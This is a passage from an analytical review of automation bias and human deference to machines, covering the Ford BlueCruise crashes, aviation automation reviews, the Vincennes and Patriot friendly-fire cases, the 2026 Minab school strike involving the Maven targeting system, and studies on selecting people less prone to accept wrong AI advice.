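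It might not have changed his behaviour. The NTSB argues that experience with a system can undo what drivers first learned about it, because they grow more confident with each uneventful trip that the car can cope. It also cites the 1993 complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as evidence that people are badly suited to monitoring automation.

In a survey that the NTSB cites, owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things when the system was driving, and thought it safer to do them then. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across manufacturers. The difference may come from design or marketing, though each company may also attract different buyers.

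Human-factors specialists also generally favor design as the remedy for error. Sheridan and Nadler rank the usual remedies by how well they work, with design first, training second and warnings near the bottom, and add that no amount of training can make up for poor design. These views rest on the profession's accumulated judgment, not on an experiment that compared the remedies.

Another likely reason is that airlines can train their pilots and test them regularly, but nobody does this for people who buy a car. The NTSB did criticise training after the Asiana crash. Its silence on education in the BlueCruise cases is therefore weak evidence against training doctors or officers, whose employers can require practice and check the results. It is stronger evidence against relying on a manual or a single briefing, and it is consistent with Skitka's finding that explaining automation errors to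 students did not reduce their omission errors.

Better design also has limits. Ford had installed the kind of camera meant to solve the problem at Williston, but it failed to detect either driver's distraction in the last five seconds before the crash. The stricter rules of Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, call for cars to warn drivers who look away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and to restart the count only after a two-second look at the road. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road were too short to restart it. An earlier warning might have helped him, but two warnings in the previous half-minute had not kept his eyes on the road.

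The NTSB therefore also favours designs that give the driver something to do. It cites research on cars that share the steering with the driver. These cars keep to the middle of the lane less precisely, but their drivers pay more attention, apparently because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Hands-free systems lose this benefit because it depends on drivers keeping their hands on the wheel.

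Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly about what Ford had designed the system to allow. Shepardson reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had three pending investigations of BlueCruise.

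### What reviews of many accidents add

Sheridan and Nadler's review lists 38 events, although its abstract gives the total as 37 accidents. Twenty involved aircraft, six involved other vehicles or spacecraft, five involved industrial processes, and the rest included a confusing ballot paper and a video-recorder remote control. They judged whether the reasons for each event lay in design, procedures, management or training, and assigned more than one of these to 29 of the 38, which supports Dekker's objection to stopping at the operator's mistake. But they chose the cases to illustrate lessons and judged the causes themselves, so their figures cannot show how common each cause is.

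Not every accident involving automation is a case of too much trust in it. Before a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a pilot should have followed the advice of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system but instead followed an air traffic controller's contrary instruction.

A team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a more systematic count in 1996, using accident and incident reports together with pilots' confidential reports. In the results quoted by Gawron, incorrect settings featured in 28% of reports, improper use of systems in 15%, and confusion about the automation's mode in only 6%. The team suspected that the last figure was too low, because pilots can hardly report confusion they were unaware of. Any count that relies on people's own reports tends to miss complacency for the same reason.

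The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) updated that work. The working group included regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers. It combined accident and incident reports from around the world with data from normal flights and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. By its own count, it produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

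The group found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. It also listed problems such as confusion about modes and mistakes in programming the flight computer, which can affect even pilots who aren't complacent. It found that pilots sometimes skip standard procedures, partly because nothing bad seems to happen when they do.

The group gave training a larger role in its recommendations than the NTSB did after the BlueCruise crashes. To reduce confusion about modes, for example, it proposed better training and procedures in the short term, and fewer and simpler modes in the long term. It also wanted airlines to make clear to pilots that they are always responsible for the flight path, and to tell them when to fly by hand.

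A working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, similarly found that training and guidance had not kept up with flight-deck technology, Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study*. The group found that this had left many pilots too reliant on automation and short of basic hand-flying skills (a later section covers the loss of skill).

The 2013 review found that pilots frequently deal with risks before they cause harm, and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this. But it found very few sources of data on these successes, and it concluded that investigators' usual methods are poorly suited to uncovering underlying influences such as a company's culture and policies. Without better records of ordinary flights, nobody can say how often pilots prevent an accident by overruling the automation, or how often they would have done better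 not to overrule it.

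## Military cases: the Vincennes, the Patriot and the Minab school strike

Soldiers and sailors may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire on what a screen shows them, and they cannot undo a launch. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes misreported accurate radar data and shot down an airliner. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as enemy missiles. In 2026, an American missile strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. According to news reports, some personnel had wrongly expected their targeting software to detect outdated intelligence. A general warning to trust machines less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have been poor advice on the Vincennes, where the radar was right.

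### What the Vincennes's instruments showed

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Its route to Dubai led straight towards the ship. The Vincennes shot the airliner down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing 290 people.

The Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988). Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed it and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and had collected accurate data. The crew's understanding of the situation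 differed from that data.

| | Recorded data | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the captain fired | Descending |
| Speed | 400–475 mph | 450 knots (about 520 mph) |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Unusually far from the centre for an airliner |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, with a code that Iranian F-14s were using |
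| Type of aircraft | Nothing that settled the question | An F-14 fighter |

The recorded speed is Fogarty's figure, from the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The speed the crew reported comes from the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

The F-14 label began with a code from a transponder, a radio device that answers a query with a code. An operator had set the ship's equipment to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. That setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the operator may have picked up another aircraft's code. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

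Captain Will Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. Three others also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently, and Fogarty's team could not explain the belief. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* called the misreading inexplicable because the ship's screens clearly showed the right information.

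One explanation, from the Naval History and Heritage Command, is that Rogers used an outdated track number. Aegis gives each contact a track number, and Rogers asked for an update on 4474. By then, the computer had moved the airliner to 4131, the number another ship was using for it, and had given 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. The answer that 4474 was descending at 450 knots was correct, but it described the jet rather than the airliner.

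If this is right, then in both the altitude error and the transponder error, a crew member attributed accurate data about one aircraft to another. That is different from seeing the airliner's own altitude and disbelieving it, and it puts part of the blame on a design that let a track number be reassigned to another aircraft without the captain noticing. But someone who looked up the airliner's own track could still have seen it climbing.

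Crowe doubted that the errors had decided the outcome, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". It had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer repeated warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe was not neutral, however. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 mph and outside its usual corridor.

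### The captain who kept quiet

David Carlson, captain of the nearby USS Sides, saw on radar that the aircraft was climbing gradually, and nobody had detected the electronic emissions of an F-14. He correctly judged it to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Aegis radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than his own.

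This is the clearest example of deference to a machine in the episode, and Carlson could not even see the screen he was deferring to. He was right that Aegis had good data, but he wrongly assumed that the people using it had understood the data. Rogers also had tactical command of the Sides at the time, so rank may have made it harder for Carlson to speak up. No one can know whether Rogers would have listened.

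### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Two later accounts give opposite descriptions of Aegis's role, and the inquiry contradicts both. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off. They are right about the climb, but Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that people still had to judge the type themselves. The sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14.

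Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that Aegis displayed the airliner with an icon that mislabelled it as a fighter, and that automation bias was a primary cause of the shootdown. According to the inquiry, the label came from the crew. It may still have misled people once it was in the system, because an officer glancing at a display could easily have mistaken a colleague's guess for the computer's finding.

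The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of automation bias. It is better described as a case of people failing to use sound system data, though some of them may have been reading sound data about the wrong aircraft.

### Training teams to decide under stress

The official report also pointed to stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. In 1990, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers gave teams simulated air-defence problems with ambiguous contacts and little time, and studied how the members shared what they knew.

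One result was a new kind of debriefing. Instructors had usually gone through an exercise in chronological order and explained the tactical mistakes. In team dimensional training, the team reviewed its own work under four headings:

- **Information exchange:** whether people passed on what they knew before anyone asked, and summarised the overall situation.
- **Communication:** whether their messages were complete, clear and in standard terms.
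- **Supporting behaviour:** whether they corrected one another's errors and helped colleagues who had too much to do.
- **Initiative and leadership:** whether they set priorities and gave guidance.

Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who worked on the programme, also trained teams to adapt to high workload. The leader gave short, regular summaries of the situation, and members learned to send information without waiting for a request. Trained teams performed better than a comparison group. On the Vincennes, a summary that included the airliner's last correct altitude would have given several people a chance to question the report that it was descending. Other researchers taught officers to consider alternative explanations for the evidence when they had time. They also designed displays that plotted a contact's altitude over time. Crowe had asked for a similar large-screen display to show whether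 a contact was ascending or descending.

Most of this training would be useful with any equipment because it concerns how people check and pass on information. But the evidence comes from exercises, and mistaken shootdowns are too rare to show whether the training prevents them.

Teaching sailors to doubt the equipment would not have been enough to protect an airliner if their default was still to treat it as hostile. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy manual, which warned that the identification equipment might well be malfunctioning and advised getting as many air units as possible to the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, sailors had to assume that the contact was an enemy.

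### Three friendly-fire incidents in 2003

The Patriot system uses radar to find and classify incoming missiles and aircraft. In its semi-automatic mode, it picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In its automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with three deaths:

1. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
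2. A day or two later, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery after mistaking its radar for an Iraqi one. Nobody was hurt.
3. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq, killing the pilot. The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

Patriot misclassified the aircraft only in the losses of the Tornado and the Hornet. In some of the incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack, which makes the approval a commission error.

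Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and followed the rules for self-defence. The battery lacked its full communications equipment and the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, so the crew had few ways to check the classification. But the ministry also found that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on the threats they would face in Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

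In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and described a chain of human and machine failures. Electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked badly, and Patriot batteries had too little information from the rest of the air-defence network. The board also criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as poorly suited to the war. The Army preferred automatic operation because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to react, and its guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default.

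Heavy missile attacks would have justified that choice, but they did not come. By the board's count, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It wrongly shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but it engaged only 11 targets in total, so nearly one in five was friendly. Even a very low rate of false alarms can be dangerous when almost all the aircraft in the sky are friendly.

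### Hawley's criticism of the drills

After the losses, the Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, to study the human side of Patriot. Hawley, who had worked on the system for decades, set out his conclusions for a general audience in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

He argues that automation changes an operator's job from controlling a system to supervising it. The machine does the routine work, and the operator handles the unusual cases, where he or she has to recognise that the machine's answer makes no sense. That takes more expertise than the old job did. In his view, the Army drew the opposite conclusion. It taught crews fixed sequences of actions and often moved people to other posts before they had gained much experience.

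A drill of this kind might show a missile on the screen and score the crew on how quickly they complete the steps to engage it. If everything the system classifies as a missile in training really is one, the crew gets faster at accepting the classification but never practises questioning it. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of crews who became biased toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's documents and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged the same habit.

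Hawley's argument fits what the British investigators found about false alarms, but nobody has compared how crews trained in drills and crews trained in judgment perform in a real war. With a minute to decide and poor communications, an expert crew might also have fired on the Tornado. But even without extra equipment, experts could have known which weapons Iraq was likely to use and how many friendly aircraft to expect near that base, and so treated a missile warning there with more suspicion.

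Failing to fire can also be deadly. In February 1991, a software fault kept a Patriot battery from engaging an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A crew that learned only to be suspicious of its system could hesitate, making a similar failure more likely.

### Minab: an unpublished inquiry

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead differ. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media for a figure of 168 children and 14 adults. But Tehran Times' *Do not forget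 Minab* gives 168 as the total, and adds that the local prosecutor later listed 156 dead, 120 of them pupils.

No release of the Pentagon's inquiry had been reported by early December. According to Egypt Independent, investigators gave their findings in April to US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike. In May, Centcom's commander told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. By October, officials were telling Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon maintained that it was still going on. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not apply while the Pentagon says the report is incomplete.

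What is known about the findings comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in September. The New Indian Express and the Hindustan Times summarise their account:

- **Outdated intelligence.** The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. Satellite images had shown changes such as walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An analyst noted some of them in 2019, but in a system with no connection to that database.
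- **Compressed time.** Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets.
- **Staffing cuts.** The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.
- **Reliance on AI.** Some Centcom personnel expected the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning system made by the company Palantir, to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence.

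Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence in its military classification stayed high. More reviewers add little protection if they all start from the same wrong record. As with the F-14 label on the Vincennes, people relied on an earlier human judgment stored in a computer and had little reason to suspect it.

### Expecting a check that the software was not making

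The expectation about Maven resembles an omission error, since people took the absence of a warning as reassurance. It differs from the examples in earlier sections, such as Skitka's flying task, where the aid was supposed to announce events and sometimes failed to. If Maven was not checking the age or consistency of intelligence at all, the absence of a warning gave people no information about either.

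Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software flags 90% of outdated records, about two will remain among the unflagged targets, so a reviewer has some reason to feel reassured when no warning appears. If the software doesn't check for outdated records, all 20 will remain, but an unflagged target will look the same to the reviewer.

A good record at other tasks makes this mistake easier. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications, matched targets with the units best placed to strike them, and suggested weapons and plans. Someone who had watched it do all this might well assume that it would also flag a seven-year-old photograph. That person needed to know which checks Maven didn't make, rather than to trust it less across the board.

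Centcom's staff also had a rule that intelligence officers should verify old target data against newer imagery or data, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Nobody has established publicly whether the people involved skipped this step because they relied on Maven, lacked time, or assumed colleagues had already done it.

### What is disputed about AI's part

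Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data Maven uses or for finding flaws in the intelligence, the Hindustan Times reports. It also says no evidence shows that its software was at fault. This is consistent with the reported finding, because if finding deficiencies was never Maven's job, the personnel who expected it to do so were wrong about the system. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. This suggests Maven previously had no adequate check of this kind.

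Accounts also differ on how the school came to be on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who say human analysts probably put the compound on a list the military had compiled over decades. But Klare describes a preliminary Centcom assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true if the software drew its list from the older one. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Oman Observer reports that Claude does not directly create targets. None of this reporting shows that an AI chose to attack the school on its own.

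Albergotti's sources think that more AI might have prevented the strike. The school appeared in public information, and software that compares satellite images could have detected the new walls and entrance. But reviewers would normally have asked for such a comparison only if they had already noticed something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone did. Officials told The New York Times in March that the strike probably resulted from "human error in wartime" rather than new technology, but that label has the limits described in the section on transport accidents and doesn't explain why so many reviewers accepted the record.

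Others put the blame higher up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the system grew, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. Commands can do this through an optional process called target vetting, but it is unclear whether Centcom did. Crootof blames the Pentagon for dismantling safeguards against civilian harm. It had hired about 166 people to work on preventing such harm after 2022 and later eliminated their positions. She also cites research that attributed half the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification, so the problem is much older than Maven.

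These criticisms can be valid even if reviewers also relied too much on AI. Analysts and managers can be responsible for the bad record, commanders for the haste and missing staff, and individual reviewers for expecting too much of the software. The anonymous accounts do not show how many people had that expectation, or what Centcom had taught them about Maven. If their training had led them to expect Maven to make the check, better training could correct the mistake (the section on courses covers governments' commitments to train military users). Training would have changed very little if they knew Maven did not make the check but had no time to do it themselves.

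## Choosing people who are less prone to defer wrongly

Airlines test applicants for flying ability before paying to train them. An employer could likewise test how applicants respond to bad advice from a machine, or look for traits that predict their response. Possible predictors include skill at the task, experience, working memory, self-confidence, trust in machines and attitudes to monitoring them. Researchers have studied all of these, but many studies measure only what people say they would do, or how often they follow advice, good or bad, and not who makes fewer errors, which is what an employer needs to know.

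### What questionnaires predict

The most widely used questionnaire is the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which asks about attitudes to automation. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh and colleagues, 1993) tested whether it predicts behaviour. In the study, 24 non-pilots did much the same simulated flying task as in the complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, with an automated routine that missed some malfunctions. Among people with high scores, those who scored higher caught fewer of the routine's failures. The correlation was −0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation within that group. Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring.

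This evidence is weak. If half of the 24 participants had high scores, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.80 to +0.20, so the true correlation could be zero.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, object that the scale mostly measures trust in particular machines, some of them obsolete, such as video recorders. One item asks whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Someone could agree and still watch an autopilot closely. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload, and gave them to 475 people online. The monitoring items had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency, measured by how seldom people said they would check the automation in imagined situations. The study therefore tested whether the items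 predicted people's other answers, not their behaviour. Applicants for a pilot's job would also know which answers the airline wanted, and could give those.

DeVries (2001), in *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, also considered proneness to boredom and everyday mental lapses, and concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent. The size of that influence matters more for selection than the fact that it exists.

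Trust has a clearer link with behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who trusted an AI system more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". However, following advice is not in itself an error, and the scores measured trust in this particular system, so an employer could not collect them before hiring anyone. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several studies of a more general trait, in which people who enjoyed effortful thinking more accepted fewer wrong AI recommendations. This outcome measures wrong deference more directly than how often people follow advice.

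Working memory is another plausible selection criterion, since people miss failures when other tasks compete for their attention. *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* examined whether working memory and sustained attention affect how slowly people respond when one failure follows another. This is useful to know about a control-room operator, but it has little bearing on whether a doctor with a single patient will believe a wrong diagnosis.

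### Skill and confidence

In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) had 210 German nurses and physicians judge photographs of chronic wounds for maceration, skin damage from moisture. Participants judged six images alone, then six with AI recommendations. Three of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned them that this could happen. The table shows how each characteristic changed the share of wrong recommendations participants agreed with, after adjusting for the others.

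| Characteristic | Change in agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|
| All images right without the AI, compared with none | −25 percentage points |
| Certificate in wound care | −13 points |
| Physician rather than nurse | −9 points |
| Woman rather than man | −8 points |
| Each extra point for the system's perceived benefit, on a seven-point scale | +2.5 points |
| Age | No effect |

Together, these characteristics accounted for about 24% of the variation. Skill and specialist training look like the best predictors, but the effect of skill is exaggerated because participants didn't judge the images on their own before seeing the AI's advice. A nurse who would have misjudged a wound anyway was counted as agreeing with the AI, so less skilled people would agree with more wrong advice even if they ignored it.

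Selecting people for self-confidence is a poor substitute for selecting them for skill. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people with more confidence in their own planning gave final answers less like the AI's, and people with more confidence in the AI gave answers more like the AI's. Neither result shows whether they were right to do so. Confident hires would probably make fewer commission errors but reject more good advice, like the national security professionals who gave little weight to advice from any source and forecast worse than the public.

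### Experience with the task, and with the machine

A 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues became a standard experiment on how experience affects deference to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the usual scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

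| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested applicants only on correct suggestions would have seen little difference between them. The more experienced groups did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those ratings wrong.

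The size of the drop is hard to interpret because wrong suggestions lowered accuracy but right ones may have raised it. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids the first problem because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that did not exist. Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both gave these scans the all-clear 63% of the time. With the false marks, the rate fell to 23% for inexperienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. For moderately experienced readers, it fell from 60% to 47%. The inexperienced readers could recognise a healthy scan, but they gave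 up that judgment when the AI disagreed. The groups were so small, though, that one unusual reader could have changed the result.

In a 2026 study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, wrong AI estimates barely affected senior radiology residents but badly misled juniors. The seniors also noticed that something was wrong. Their median confidence in the estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the juniors. All the seniors had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the study cannot show whether general experience or that training helped them.

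Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, had 21 clinicians review children's records with an AI that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. The published percentages imply that these results rest on only four decisions by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians.

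All of these results concern wrong advice that the reader could see on the screen. Experience may protect less when the AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional mammogram readers from NHS breast screening examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

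Long experience with a machine can make people worse at catching its failures. Kücking and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, outside medicine, in which high reliability and long use of the same system contributed to greater trust and poorer performance. Over thousands of hours in the air, a pilot learns what a real engine fire looks like, but also that the alerting system is nearly always right. Experienced pilots could therefore miss more failures than newer colleagues. In Mosier's simulator, nearly all the airline pilots shut down a healthy engine despite their experience. Selecting applicants by flight hours would reward experience with flying and experience with the alerting system equally.

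### AI knowledge and changing one's answer

Knowing about AI might help people judge its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their features, and practised on five with feedback. They then identified ten more under time pressure, with some features hidden. After most answers, they received a randomly correct or incorrect recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

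People switched more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. In that case, they switched most for a human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more for an AI.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on familiarity with AI, experience using it and a short quiz. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people with the lowest scores switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the highest scores. They interpret this pattern as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. In their view, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

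The curve shows how often people changed their answers, but not how often those changes were mistakes. Better evidence comes from people who had done poorly during practice. Among them, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

The fall at the top of the curve is also less certain than it looks. The published coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people who know nothing about AI.

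Less skilled people were also more likely to switch after AI advice. Those who had identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five. This difference is reasonable, since advice that contradicts a skilled person is more likely to be wrong.

### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

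| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |
| Predicted rate of adopting the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |

The first two rows appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The third row comes from a statistical model and better shows how often wrong advice misled people. On either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often.

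The similar figures in the second row probably do not show that the cadets were as averse to good advice as the public. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so 44.4% of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. Many participants must have given the right answer before seeing the advice and kept it, so they were counted as averse to advice they agreed with.

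The difference between cadets and the public in adopting wrong advice is more convincing, but it could arise because West Point trains people to judge advice or because it admits people who already can. The cadets were much better at the task during practice, before any adviser was involved. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice performance, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of adopting wrong advice were still only about 0.4 times the public's. However, five practice aircraft are a crude measure of ability, and the adjustment could not cover unmeasured traits such as diligence. The cadets had also passed a demanding admissions process and took the survey for course credit.

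The surveys were also three years apart. The public took part in 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot, and the cadets in May 2025. Three years of using AI and seeing its mistakes could change how people respond to its advice, even on a task that requires no knowledge of technology. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying aircraft is such a task.

None of the other characteristics in the model, including practice accuracy and AI background, significantly predicted who adopted wrong advice. This is awkward for the idea of selecting people by their place on Horowitz and Kahn's curve. Testing the same cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would show how much they improve at West Point, especially alongside a similar group at an ordinary university. (The section on courses describes a trial with physicians who had all taken an AI-literacy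 course.)

### Atlas Air 3591: a hiring failure

Even a good predictor is useless to an employer who never sees it. On 23 February 2019, Atlas Air Flight 3591, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo to Houston, dived into Trinity Bay, killing all three people aboard. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020) explains that the first officer, who was flying, had probably knocked a switch with his wrist or watch. This activated the go-around mode, which makes an aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. The acceleration probably made him feel, wrongly, that the nose was pitching up steeply. He pushed it down, overriding the autopilot, and cried out that they were stalling, although the aircraft's speed and pitch were not consistent with a stall. It crashed 32 seconds after the mode change.

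The first officer overrode the automation when he should have checked his instruments, so this was not a case of deference to advice. The captain was busy preparing for the approach and took too long to intervene.

The crash matters here because of how the first officer got the job. Atlas had rated him "highly recommended", but he had left two airlines without completing initial training, failed tests at a third, and tried and failed to become a captain at a fourth. Instructors at several airlines described him as overwhelmed and impulsive when something unexpected happened. He hid the first two jobs from Atlas. The fourth airline sent its records, but they described the failed promotion as "returning to FO" (first officer). Neither Atlas's personnel staff nor the outside agent who reviewed the records recognised the phrase as a warning, and nobody asked him about it.

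Congress ordered a national database of pilots' records in 2010, but in 2019 the database still lacked records from former employers. The NTSB listed this delay as a contributing factor, along with weaknesses in how the industry selects and assesses pilots. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody knows what Atlas would have done if it had seen the pilot's full history. The investigation also doesn't show how many pilots with similar records fly safely, which an airline would need to know before deciding to reject all such applicants.

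### What a valid test would need

An NTSB report lists the usual steps for building a selection system. An employer analyses the job, defines performance in measurable terms, finds reliable predictors of it, tests whether they work, sets a pass mark, examines its fairness and documents the analysis. The report cites a 2012 survey by the International Air Transport Association, which concluded that only a minority of airlines had a structured, scientifically based system.

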